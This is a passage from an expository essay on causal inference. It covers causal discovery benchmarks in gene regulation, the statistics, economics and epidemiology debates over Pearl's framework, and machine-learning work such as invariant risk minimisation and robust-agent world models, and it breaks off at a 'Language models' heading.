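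Databases of known biological interactions are a more independent check. Methods are scored on both the share of their arrows that are right and the share of known interactions they find, with 1 being perfect. For K562, Mean Difference scored 0.168, Guanlab 0.223, GIES 0.023 and GES 0.013. The contest methods matched the databases better than GIES and GES did, but GRNBoost scored 0.175 without any interventional data, and all of these scores are low. The databases are incomplete, and Chevalley and colleagues note that they favour well-studied genes.

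In November 2026, Sprengel and Velten reported a similar gap between simulated and real cells in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*. In simulations with ten genes and no measurement noise, AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated data, scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, followed by DCDI at 0.90, Mean Difference at 0.80 and GIES at 0.76. They then applied the programs to data from an experiment on melanoma cells in which 221 targeted genes passed quality control.

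Sprengel and Velten compared the graphs by dividing the number of arrows that two graphs share by the number that appear in either. Among the programs that could handle all 221 genes, the highest overlap between any two was 4.8%. Two nearly correct graphs would overlap far more than that, so at most one of these programs can be nearly right. Mean Difference usually scored highest at predicting which genes respond, while several causal methods scored close to the random baseline. They advise biologists to try such programs but interpret the results cautiously.

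Computer predictions might fill in for experiments that nobody has done, but the evidence is mixed. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* added predicted experiments to real ones and lowered the false omission rate of methods from the CausalBench contest. That rate counts only missed effects, so a model could lower it and still add false arrows. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang ran four causal discovery algorithms on predictions from four models and found that exaggerated effects made the recovered networks worse.

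### Where the errors come from

**Hidden common causes.** GES, GIES, PC and DCDI could not process all the genes in CausalBench at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups and ran the programs on each group. A gene in one group that affects two genes in another then becomes a hidden common cause. Cells also differ in their stage of growth and division, which affects many genes at once. Even the wind tunnel has a hidden common cause, because outside air pressure affects all its gauges.

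Sachs and colleagues say their program missed the three connections because of feedback loops. Gene regulation is also full of feedback loops, and Chevalley and colleagues suspect that Mean Difference and Guanlab did well partly because both methods allow such loops.

Measurement error can put false links in a learned graph. Suppose Z is X plus noise and Y is Z plus noise, where X and both noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. X and Y are then independent given Z. But if an instrument adds an independent error with variance 2 to Z, the correlation between X and Y given the measured value is about 0.41. PC would keep a false link between X and Y, and would do so more reliably with more data. Measurements of single cells often record a gene as inactive when it is active. When Sprengel and Velten added errors of this kind to their simulations, the scores of DCDI and AVICI fell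 sharply.

**Small samples.** When Sachs and colleagues reran their analysis with 420 cells instead of 5,400, the graph's accuracy fell by 11 arrows. In Sprengel and Velten's simulations, DCDI and AVICI needed thousands of cells to compete with simpler methods.

**Averaging over cells.** When Sachs and colleagues replaced the 420 single cells with 420 averages over many cells, they lost another five arrows. Averages can hide how one molecule responds to another. Suppose Y is on in a cell exactly when Z exceeds 1.5. If Z is 1 in every cell of a sample, Y is off in every cell. If Z is 0 in half the cells of another sample and 2 in the rest, Z still averages 1, but Y is on in half the cells. The average of Z therefore does not determine the average of Y, although Z determines Y in each cell.

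The T-cell study did not always measure the property through which one protein affected another. One of the chemicals it used, U0126, stops Mek from activating Erk, but the instrument measured the amount of Mek carrying phosphate groups. A program that treats U0126 as setting that measurement to a low value therefore has a false description of the experiment. Raf can carry phosphate groups in several places, and the team measured only one of them. As a result, the graph has an arrow from PKC to Mek for an influence that passes through Raf at the other places.

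These failures don't contradict the theorems, which apply only when their assumptions hold. Where the assumptions are roughly true, the theory often does well. In the light tunnel, for example, Gamella and colleagues used regression to predict one sensor's reading. A model that used only the sensor's direct causes gave the most stable predictions when the researchers changed other parts of the system. Models with more variables predicted better at first, but worse after interventions on those variables. Invariant causal prediction relies on this pattern.

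The failure in the wind tunnel is harder to classify, because the data seemed to suit the algorithm. The theorems usually assume unlimited data, so they do not rule out such a failure. Even correct theorems are little help in learning a network of genes if several of their conditions are false in every cell.

### A useful list from a doubtful graph

A biologist may need only some idea of which experiment to do next, rather than the whole graph. In *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data*, Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues (2010) tested whether causal discovery could suggest experiments on yeast. They had measurements of 5,361 genes in only 63 cultures of ordinary yeast. Their method, IDA, estimates an equivalence class of graphs and calculates how large one gene's effect on another could be across the graphs in that class. It then ranks the effects using the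 resulting range for each.

The team checked the ranking against 234 other strains of yeast, each with one gene deleted. These strains provided about 1.25 million measured effects of one gene on another, and the team counted the largest 10% as hits.

| Method | Hits among its top 50 predictions |
|---|---|
| IDA | 33 |
| Lasso regression | 10 |
| Elastic-net regression | 8 |
| Random guessing | 5 |

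The two regression methods select useful predictors without a causal model. A laboratory that checked IDA's top 50 predictions would have found more than six times as many large effects as one that guessed, even though 63 cultures were too few to expect an accurate graph of 5,361 genes and there were surely hidden common causes. Maathuis and colleagues say that such predictions can never replace experiments but can show which experiments are likely to be worth doing.

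This seems to be the best practical case for causal discovery in biology, although the result is narrow. There were about 125,000 hits to find, so 33 correct predictions at the top of the list are little evidence about the rest. Maathuis and colleagues expected the method to work on other problems because it has a mathematical justification. One reason to doubt this is that PC, which also learns an equivalence class from observational data, had weak results in CausalBench, although CausalBench did not test IDA itself.

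The argument also depends on someone doing the experiments. A yeast laboratory would soon discover which 17 of the 50 predictions were wrong. An economist or epidemiologist with a similar list often could not run the experiments, and would have no easy way to identify the wrong predictions.

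## Why did statistics, economics and epidemiology receive the framework differently?

*Biometrika* printed Pearl's 1995 paper with nine comments and his reply. Pearl is the only source for the story that Dawid overruled all the negative reviewers, though a Statistics Views interview with Dawid, *The thing about statistics is there's not necessarily a right answer*, confirms that he edited the journal. The published comments were friendlier than the story suggests. Glenn Shafer called the paper "innovative and useful", and Imbens and Rubin thought it could reduce confusion between statisticians and econometricians. Most critics accepted the mathematics but asked when anyone could rely on the assumptions.

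### The 1995 discussion

Freedman considered a model in which sex affects education and both affect income. To predict the effect of more education from it, an analyst must assume that changing a person's education would leave that person's disturbance unchanged. Freedman called this "a tall order" and asked how anyone could test it. He agreed that Pearl had stated the assumptions sharply. But he wrote that "validation of causal models remains an unresolved problem", and thought it would be a considerable overstatement to say that Pearl had supplied ways to validate the assumptions.

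Pearl answered that scientists cannot re-test every assumption in every study. They use the conclusions of one study as assumptions in the next, so they need a language for recording those conclusions. This is a fair description of science, but it supports an assumption only if an earlier study tested it, and many missing arrows in a typical diagram represent assumptions that no study has tested.

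Rosenbaum's first example was vitamin C. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling gave it to patients with advanced cancer, compared them with untreated patients, and reported strong evidence that it prolonged life. A randomised trial in 1985 found no such evidence. Rosenbaum wrote that both studies had the same diagram, treatment → survival, and only the trial gave the right answer. Pearl replied that the diagrams differ, because without randomisation treatment and survival may share a hidden cause, making the effect unidentifiable. He replied similarly to Rosenbaum's clofibrate example, described earlier.

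Pearl was right about the diagrams. However, Cameron and Pauling had said that their two groups were nearly random samples of the same population, so they would probably have drawn the same diagram as Rosenbaum. Drawing it would have exposed their assumption to criticism, but would not have shown them that it was wrong.

Rosenbaum wanted a "warrant", or reason to believe, for each assumption. Randomisation can provide one. So can a conclusion that survives large violations of the assumptions, as the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer does. He also cited the statistician Ronald Fisher's advice to "make your theories elaborate" by working out many different consequences of a causal hypothesis and checking each one. Rosenbaum considered this the opposite of Pearl's search for conditions that are only just sufficient to identify an effect.

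Shafer questioned the idea of intervention itself. In Pearl's eelworm example, one hidden variable is the number of birds that eat the worms. Shafer pointed out that nobody could fix that number exactly, and that trying to might affect the crop in other ways. He preferred to define causes as steps in a tree that describes how events unfold in nature, whether or not people can control them. Cox and Wermuth raised a similar problem in medicine. If doctors "set" a patient's diastolic blood pressure, they presumably also have to set the systolic pressure, and perhaps many biochemical variables.

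Pearl replied to Shafer that he meant hypothetical interventions, which anyone with a model can imagine. He added that if a real intervention has side effects, the analyst should represent it as several interventions at once. That works if the analyst knows what the side effects are, but this is hard to know in the case of blood pressure.

Imbens and Rubin objected that some useful knowledge does not fit easily into a graph. For example, a doctor may know that a treatment helps people who start out sick and does nothing for those who start out healthy, but the graph has the same arrows whether or not this is true. They said they would remain sceptical "until we see convincing applications of Pearl's approach to substantive questions". Pearl answered that warnings against overconfidence had "done more harm to statistics than graphs could ever do". He defended graphs at length but did not supply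 such an application.

### Epidemiologists and the choice of control variables

Epidemiologists had an obvious use for the diagrams. They often study exposures that nobody can randomise, and have to decide which of dozens of other recorded variables to control for.

They also already had a causal definition of the problem. In 1986 Sander Greenland and Robins used potential outcomes to sort people by their four possible responses to an exposure, like Bob's four possible responses to Ann. They called people who fall ill whether exposed or not "doomed". Suppose 10% of an exposed group are doomed and another 20% fall ill only because of the exposure, for a total of 30%. In the unexposed group, 25% are doomed and nobody else falls ill. The observed difference is 5 percentage points, but the exposure harmed 20% of the people exposed. The comparison fails because the groups contain different shares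 of doomed people, and researchers can't identify who is doomed. A diagram lets a researcher use knowledge of what affects what to judge whether two groups are comparable, without having to guess people's response types.

Greenland, Pearl and Robins explained this use of diagrams in the journal *Epidemiology* in 1999. Two of the three were already well known in the field, which surely helped. Pearl remembers that epidemiologists immediately recognised the value of the back-door criterion. He told the statistician David Hand in an interview that diagrams had become "a second language" in epidemiology (Pearl 2020, *What Statisticians Want to Know about Causal Inference*).

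Only a small share of published health research reported using DAGs, however. Peter Tennant and colleagues reviewed applied health research from 1999 to 2017 and found 234 articles that did, though the review would have missed researchers who used a diagram without mentioning it. About three in five of these articles showed a graph, and about half stated which control variables the graph implied. Some epidemiologists also resisted the framework. In 2016 Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith argued that the emphasis on DAGs was narrowing the field's idea of causal explanation, and Pearl responded in *Comments on 'The Tale Wagged by the DAG'* (2018).

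### Seat belts and the quarrel with Rubin

The best-known dispute in statistics began with a question about control variables. Rubin's school often uses propensity scores, which give each person's probability of receiving the treatment based on measured characteristics. Analysts then compare treated and untreated people with similar scores. In 2008 Ian Shrier wrote to *Statistics in Medicine* to ask Rubin whether this could increase bias. The example he had in mind was the M-graph, named after its shape:

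X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y

Here X is the treatment, Y is the outcome, and U₁ and U₂ are unmeasured variables. Z is a collider, like attendance at open evenings in the tutoring example, so controlling for it creates bias.

In *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, Pearl (2009) argued that Rubin's own work on tobacco litigation may have controlled for a variable that introduces bias. Its list of control variables began with seat-belt use. Wearing a seat belt affects neither smoking nor lung disease. But a person's attitude to social norms may affect both seat-belt use and smoking, and a person's concern for health may affect both seat-belt use and lung disease. If the two attitudes are independent, controlling for seat-belt use biases the estimate of smoking's effect on lung disease.

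Pearl quotes Rubin as replying that the Bayesian approach essentially requires conditioning on everything observed, and that leaving out some observed variables was "nonscientific ad hockery". Rubin also thought exact M-graphs were rare, like a cone balanced on its tip. Pearl answered that the bias follows from the arrows whatever their strengths, so it does not depend on finely balanced numbers.

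A calculation helps to separate the two claims. Suppose all relationships are linear, X has no effect on Y, every variable has variance 1, and every arrow has the same strength. An analyst can mistakenly control for Z when it is the collider in an M-graph, or fail to control for Z when it is an ordinary confounder (X ← Z → Y).

| Strength of each arrow | False effect from controlling for the collider | False effect from ignoring the confounder |
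|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.32 | 0.49 |

Controlling for a collider always does some harm here, as Pearl said, but ignoring a confounder does more. The M-graph bias involves four arrows, so it shrinks quickly when they are weak. In *Reply to Professor Pearl’s Comment*, Ding and Miratrix (2015) likewise agreed that adjustment in an exact M-graph creates bias, but argued that the bias is generally small and concluded that "in an uncertain world, adjustment is more likely to help than hurt".

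So Pearl won the mathematical argument, but Rubin's advice is often a tolerable rule of thumb for someone who knows little about Z, though not for someone who knows that Z is a collider. Rubin did not concede. He cited this exchange as an example of the "bad practical advice" that graphs can encourage, in a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda)*. He thought the greatest danger was confusing the science with the assignment mechanism, the process that determines who gets which treatment.

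The statistician Andrew Gelman, a former student of Rubin, tried to mediate in *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference* (2009), where he admitted that he had never been able to understand Pearl's notation. He also objected that in the social and environmental problems he studied, "nothing is zero, everything matters to some extent", so he saw little point in asking whether an arrow exists. This objection is serious because the do-calculus relies on missing arrows, and none are missing if every variable affects every later one and hidden causes link them all.

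Pearl replied in the comments that researchers do know some of these zeros; for example, they know that seat belts do not cause lung disease. Two weeks later, in *Resolution is Fast Approaching*, Pearl (2009) announced that Gelman had settled the clash by writing that "conditioning depends on how the model is set up". Pearl's interpretation of Gelman's words was generous to both sides, but Rubin had no part in it.

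Other statisticians were cautious but not hostile. Cox and Wermuth (2004), in *Causality*, wrote that Pearl had established conditions for causal conclusions but that checking them "may be difficult". They stressed that strong causal claims usually rest on a chain of different studies. In 1941, for example, an Australian doctor noticed that many babies with a particular eye malformation had mothers who had been pregnant during a rubella epidemic. It took many further studies to show that the malformation occurs only if the mother is first exposed to the virus in the first three months of pregnancy.

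### Prizes and *The Book of Why*

Computer scientists gave Pearl their highest honour, the Turing Award for 2011, partly for his "calculus for probabilistic and causal reasoning". In 2018 he and the science writer Dana Mackenzie argued for the framework to general readers in *The Book of Why*, which described a "Causal Revolution" that most statisticians had missed.

One of its main exhibits was Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment looks helpful in every subgroup and harmful overall. Here are invented results for 200 patients:

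| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Group B | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Everyone | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Suppose group B had a more severe form of the disease before treatment, and doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases. Severity is then a confounder, so the subgroup results are correct and the drug raises recovery by 10 points. Suppose instead that doctors assigned the drug by coin flip, and group B consists of patients whose blood pressure was high after treatment, often because of the drug. The totals are then correct, and the drug lowers recovery by 20 points. The table is the same in both cases, so no calculation on it can determine which case is true.

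Pearl told a sceptical reviewer, the statistician Kevin Gray, that the vast majority of statisticians could not solve the paradox in this sense. He cited a 2014 debate in *The American Statistician* in which, he said, no other participant had given a method for choosing between the subgroups and the totals. That is suggestive, but a handful of articles cannot show what most statisticians can do. He also guessed, without offering data, that the book had already doubled the number who could solve it.

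In his review, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), Gelman strongly agreed with one of the book's central points, that deciding which way the arrows run is a different task from estimating how large the effects are. But he doubted that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. Later that year, in *Causal inference I recommend the classical approach* (2019), he said he preferred to compare an observational study with a hypothetical experiment. Pearl took the review seriously because he thought Gelman spoke for many practising statisticians who rarely discuss causation (*More on Gelman’s views of causal inference*, 2019).

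The book's history also deserves some caution. In *Telling and Re-telling History*, a note cut from the book for length, Pearl and Mackenzie (2019) argued openly for a "whiggish" account of causation, one that judges the past by how far it led to present knowledge. Such an account naturally presents people who worked without diagrams as obstacles.

### What economists wanted from a model

Pearl received Heckman and Pinto's critique in 2013 and answered it that year in *Reflections on Heckman and Pinto's "Causal Analysis After Haavelmo"*. Heckman and Pinto had replaced "do" with an operator called "fix", which they considered closer to Haavelmo's thinking. In the tutoring example, "do" means giving every student a tutor, while "fix" means imagining that the school assigns tutors at random and then looking at the students who got one. Both give a pass rate of 50%, and Pearl argued that the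 two operators always lead to the same conclusions. He thought "do" was closer to actual policy. For example, when a manufacturer that has always let its price follow its costs decides to double the price, it replaces the old pricing equation with a number.

Their more important objection was that a graph cannot show restrictions on the form of the equations, which economists often need. Suppose a lottery offers places on a training course. 40% of the winners take the training, while 10% of the losers find a place elsewhere, and winners later earn an average of $300 a year more than losers. As in the voucher example, assume that the offer affects earnings only through training and that winning discourages nobody from training. Training then raises earnings by an average of 300/0.3 = $1,000 a year for the 30% of people whose behaviour the offer changes.

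Without the second assumption, this answer can be wrong. If 5% of people would train only if they lost, and training lowered their earnings by $1,000, then the people who would train because they won would gain only about $714. The graph is the same in both cases and, as with the vouchers, is not enough on its own to identify the average effect.

Pearl denied that this was a limitation. He compared it with Greek geometry, in which geometers asked what they could construct with only a straightedge and compass, without forbidding other tools. He correctly noted that an analyst who needs a further assumption can state it in the language of counterfactuals, which structural causal models include. But the assumption that determines the answer is then written in potential-outcome notation, which economists already had, so the graph may not seem worth learning for this purpose.

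Imbens developed the economists' case in a long essay in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2020. He wrote that many studies in economics involve few variables and a familiar design, such as a lottery or a change in the law, for which researchers already know what they can identify. Potential outcomes also fit easily with economic models of supply and demand, and with effects that differ from person to person. He still saw no convincing examples of graphs improving empirical work in economics, which he and Rubin had asked for in 1995. The following year he shared the Nobel prize in economics with David Card and Joshua Angrist. He and Angrist received their half for methods of causal analysis, including ways to analyze lotteries like the one above.

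The prizes show how highly each tradition stood in its own discipline, but they don't settle the argument. A minority of economists use graphs. Karim Chalak and Halbert White analysed the front-door model in 2012, the first economists to do so according to Pearl, and Scott Cunningham's textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape* (2021) has a chapter on DAGs. Pearl has said that he finds the "graph-avoiding frameworks" that dominate economics the most disappointing.

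### Weighing the explanations

Pearl attributes the resistance to unfamiliar notation, tradition and loyalty to "tightly guarded communities". Economists, he wrote in 2013, "are still scared of graphs". Gelman's confession about notation gives this explanation some support. So does a 1995 remark by Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes that they had heard many statistically trained people deny that two independent causes become dependent once their combined effect is known. A graph makes this dependence easy to see. But diagrams were just as new to most epidemiologists, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain why they responded differently.

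The critics have kept to the same explanation, that the framework has too few applications. Gelman repeated it in *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models*, an exchange with Pearl's former student Elias Bareinboim. Bareinboim wanted to see each method demonstrated on a toy example, where everyone knows the right answer, while Gelman was "more convinced by live applications". Both requests were reasonable, because a toy problem can show that a method is wrong, as the M-graph did for the advice to control for everything, but it cannot show that real researchers know enough to draw the graph.

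The three fields probably responded differently mainly because they work on different problems. An epidemiologist with forty measured variables and no experiment needs the back-door criterion. An economist who expects people to choose treatments for unrecorded reasons will doubt that any set of controls is enough, and will look instead for random assignment, such as a lottery. Statisticians trained on designed experiments assign treatments themselves, so they have less need to reason about how treatments are assigned. This explanation is incomplete, because economists also run many regressions with long lists of controls, and a collider among those controls can bias the results just as easily.

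Pearl's relations with some critics have since become calmer. In 2022 he described Dawid's approach as compatible with causal graphs in many respects, though Heckman and Pinto still distinguished Haavelmo's framework from Pearl's in 2023. Cox and Wermuth questioned in 1995 whether researchers know enough to rely on a causal graph, and Wu and Robeva raised a similar doubt in 2026 while extending Pearl's front-door criterion.

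## How did the framework enter machine learning, and what has it changed there?

Pearl's framework came out of artificial intelligence, but for years it had little influence on machine learning, where most researchers wanted accurate predictions and did not ask about causes. Its main venue was the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which began in 1985. Verma and Pearl presented their theorem on equivalent graphs there, and Balke and Pearl presented their bounds on counterfactuals.

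In the 2000s two European groups brought these ideas closer to the mainstream. At the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, Bernhard Schölkopf, who was already well known for other work in machine learning, worked with Dominik Janzing and other colleagues on how to tell cause from effect in pairs of variables. At ETH Zurich, Peter Bühlmann's group developed IDA and GIES. It also developed invariant causal prediction with Jonas Peters, who had come from Tübingen. Public contests also drew people in, including one from 2008 in which entrants had to predict an outcome after some of the other variables had been manipulated. Since 2022 the field has had its own conference, CLeaR (Causal Learning and Reasoning).

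### When do unlabelled data help?

A program that learns to classify needs examples labelled with the right answers, and people usually have to supply those labels. Unlabelled examples are much easier to get, and semi-supervised learning tries to use both kinds. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued that whether the unlabelled examples help depends on the direction of the causal arrow between the input and the label.

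Suppose the program has to predict Y from X. Unlabelled examples reveal only the distribution P(X), but the program needs P(Y | X). If X causes Y, then P(Y | X) describes the mechanism that produces Y. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that such a mechanism contains no information about how often each value of X occurs, and vice versa. More data on X are then useless for learning it. If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X | Y), and

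P(X) = Σ_y P(X | y) × P(y)

The distribution of X now depends on the same two ingredients that determine P(Y | X), so it can be informative.

For example, suppose a disease raises a substance in the blood from about 0 to about 10, give or take 1. A thousand unlabelled blood tests will form two clusters, and one labelled patient from each is enough to classify the rest. Now suppose instead that a drug causes a side effect above some unknown dose. A thousand prescriptions show which doses doctors choose, not where the threshold is. (If doctors already avoid dangerous doses, the prescriptions do contain a clue, but then the assumption is false.)

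Anticausal learning, which means predicting a cause from its effect, is common. When someone writes a 7, the intention to write a 7 causes the image, and a program that reads handwriting infers the intention from the image. Schölkopf recalls in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) that his group noticed how often classifiers did this.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked the prediction against three earlier studies. One had tried a semi-supervised method on 31 regression datasets. Unlabelled data lowered the error in all seven datasets where the target caused some of the inputs (p = 0.016, the smallest value this test can give for that many datasets), but made little improvement in the nine where the inputs caused the target (p = 0.65). Two collections of classification problems fitted the same pattern, but together they had only four datasets where the inputs caused the target.

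This evidence is modest, because the team sorted the datasets by its own judgement and nine datasets are too few to establish that a benefit is absent. But the prediction was surprising, nobody had derived it from statistics alone, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results in language processing.

### Carrying a result to another population

Elias Bareinboim and Pearl also used causal graphs to infer an effect in one population from an experiment in another, a problem they call transportability. They add square nodes to the graph. An arrow from a square into a variable means that the two populations may differ in how that variable responds to its parents. If no square points to a variable, the analyst assumes that it responds to its parents in the same way in both populations.

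Suppose a randomised trial in one town finds that tutoring (X) raises the pass rate (Y) by 10 percentage points among well-off students and by 30 points among the rest. In that town 80% of students are well-off, so the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points. In a second town only 40% are well-off, and the towns differ in no other relevant way. The square therefore points into family wealth (Z). With a star for the second town, ordinary probability gives

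P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P\*(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z | do(x))

Once we know Z and have set X, d-separation shows that Y is independent of the square, so the first factor is the same in both towns. Tutoring does not affect wealth, so the second factor is simply P\*(z). The result is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The formula combines the first town's trial with the second town's census and gives an effect of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 points.

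The correct formula can depend on where the square points, even when the data are the same. Suppose the trial recorded car ownership as a sign of wealth, and families in the second town are just as rich but own fewer cars because the trains are good. The square then points into car ownership, and the effect of 14 points carries over unchanged. Reweighting by car ownership would treat the second town as poorer than it is. If the second town sets a different exam, the square points into Y, and the effect there cannot be estimated from the trial alone.

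In 2012 Bareinboim and Pearl published completeness results for such problems, so an analyst can tell when no formula exists. As with missing arrows, though, the conclusion depends on the analyst being right to leave squares out, and data from the first town cannot show whether a needed square is missing. Schölkopf and colleagues objected that the diagrams use conditional independences to express what stays the same across populations, and these cannot describe a case where the function linking cause to effect is the same in both populations but the noise differs.

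### Invariant risk minimisation

Transportability requires a graph over named variables, but a photograph has only pixels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues tried to get some of the same benefit without a graph. They imagine a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. It can do well on these photographs by relying on the background, but then fail on a cow at the beach. If the photographs come from several countries, the link between cows and grass will probably vary between countries, so the program should rely on features that stay the same, such as the shape of a cow.

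Their worked example has three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance v

Y = X₁ + noise with variance v

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

In one training environment v is 10 and in the other it is 20. The best linear predictions of Y are as follows:

| Predictors | v = 10 | v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₂ | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

Only the rule that uses the cause, X₁, alone is the same in both environments. Ordinary training pools the data and relies mostly on X₂, because that gives the smallest error. If someone later sets X₂ to a million, the trained model's predictions will be wrong by about 900,000, while the rule based on X₁ is unaffected.

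Invariant causal prediction also looks for stability, but it tests sets of given variables. It would reject the correct set here because the noise in Y varies between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues instead let a neural network compute features from the raw data. They look for features that let a single classifier be the best possible in every environment. This is hard to compute, so in practice they add a penalty to the usual training error. The penalty is large if multiplying the network's output by a constant would reduce the error in any one environment.

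For a harder test they coloured images of handwritten digits red or green. The program had to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones. They deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a program that identified every digit correctly would score 75%. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. A program that relied on colour alone would average 85% in training and score 10% in the test.

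*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) then compared invariant risk minimisation, which David Lopez-Paz had helped to invent, and seven other methods with ordinary training. The two researchers trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections, keeping one environment out of training at a time. The results depended heavily on how they chose each method's settings, such as the size of the penalty.

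| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, all seven | Invariant risk minimisation, all seven | Ordinary training, coloured digits | Invariant risk minimisation, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A training environment held back | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

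The method clearly beat ordinary training only on the coloured digits, and only when the researchers could look at the test environment while choosing the settings, which nobody can do in real use. No other method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average either.

Theorists found reasons for this. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a predictor can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly in training and still, on data that differ enough, behave like a predictor trained the ordinary way. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes failures of the practical version on variants of the coloured digits. *ERM++* (2023) reports that ordinary training with more careful tuning beat all the recent rivals on Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests.

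Researchers are still pursuing the idea. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most methods performed about as well as ordinary training on another benchmark, but it reported gains on almost every dataset for its own causally motivated method. Given the record of earlier methods, independent researchers need to test this result.

### Finding the variables themselves

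Causal representation learning has the more ambitious aim of recovering hidden causal variables from raw measurements such as pixels. This is impossible without further assumptions. For example, if the hidden variables are normally distributed, they can form the same round cloud in which LiNGAM cannot find the right axes.

Data from several environments can help. Suppose that in the three-variable example we can measure only A = X₁ + X₂ and B = X₁ − X₂ instead of X₁ and X₂. Neither A nor B causes Y, so selecting among the measured variables would not work. But (A + B)/2 equals X₁, which predicts Y the same way in every environment.

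Arjovsky and colleagues proved a general version of this. It requires four conditions:

- The hidden cause affects Y linearly, with added noise that averages zero and is independent of the cause.
- The d recorded variables are linear mixtures of the cause and other hidden variables.
- Some linear combination of the recorded variables recovers the cause exactly.
- The training environments differ enough from one another, and there are more than d − r + d/r of them, where r is the number of independent combinations that the program keeps.

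Any linear rule that is invariant across the training environments is then invariant across all the others too. In the example with A and B, d is 2 and r is 1, so the theorem requires more than three environments. With 1,000 recorded variables and 500 combinations, it requires more than 502. Arjovsky and colleagues call this pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a version for nonlinear mixtures, such as images. The theorem also recovers only what is needed to predict Y, not a graph of the hidden variables.

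Later work replaced the requirement of linearity with other assumptions. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), changing a learned causal variable altered a generated digit's shape but not its colour, as one would hope. But coloured digits are much simpler than a photograph of a street, where nobody has a list of the true variables to check against.

### Can a system learn about causes by watching?

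Pearl has argued for years that standard machine learning can only derive probabilities from data, and that predicting the effects of actions or imagining counterfactuals requires a model of how the data arose. He often compares today's systems to Babylonian astronomers, who predicted the sky more accurately than the Greeks but had no theory that could have led them to measure the Earth. *QOTD*, a TechRadar column, was still quoting him in November 2026 on "machines with truly impressive abilities but no intelligence" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

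The causal hierarchy theorem supports part of this. In the earlier pair of models with a hidden common cause, tutoring had an effect of 0.6 in one and no effect in the other, but both produced the same table. Neither a person nor a program could tell from that table alone which model was right, however large the program or long the table.

But the theorem is about data on the variables themselves, recorded while nobody interferes, and text can also include the results of interventions. If a program reads in a journal article that a school assigned tutors at random and 80% of the tutored students passed, against 20% of the others, it has enough information to choose between the two models without running an experiment itself. Text also contains causal assumptions, such as that rain wets pavements, and textbooks on the do-calculus. So the theorem does not show that a system trained on text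 must fail at causal reasoning. It is an even weaker argument against agents, which are programs that can run experiments and observe the results.

Text contains results only from experiments that somebody has run and reported, sometimes wrongly. For a new drug or a newly built machine, a system without experiments or good assumptions can again learn only from the table of data.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

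Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know if it makes good decisions even after its environment has changed.

An invented example shows how their proof works. An agent bets on whether a student will pass an exam. The school announces that with probability q it will give the student a tutor, and that otherwise it will fail the student whatever happens. The best bet is "pass" if

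q × P(pass | do(tutor)) > 1/2

If the agent switches its bet at q = 0.625, the probability of passing with a tutor must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If it switches at about 0.833 when the school offers no tutor, the probability of passing without one is 0.6. We can therefore calculate from the bets alone that tutoring adds 20 percentage points. Richens and Everitt show that with enough such mixtures of interventions, one can reconstruct the causal graph and all its probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's success.

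Their theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The agent chooses well after every possible mixture of interventions on the environment's variables, including variables it cannot observe.
- It knows which change has occurred.
- Its decision does not affect the environment. A bet qualifies, but steering a car does not.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.

The result holds for almost all environments, except some with finely tuned numbers. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak arrows may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

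Here, an agent has "learned a causal model" if someone could work out the model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not contain anything like a graph, so a giant table listing the best bet for every announcement would count. The theorem does not show that any existing system is robust enough to qualify. It supports Pearl's view that causal knowledge is necessary for robust behaviour, while allowing that a system may acquire this knowledge without a designer building it in.

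A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), covers agents that pursue goals over many steps and do affect their environment. It finds that an agent that optimizes only for the next step does not need a world model.

### Language models

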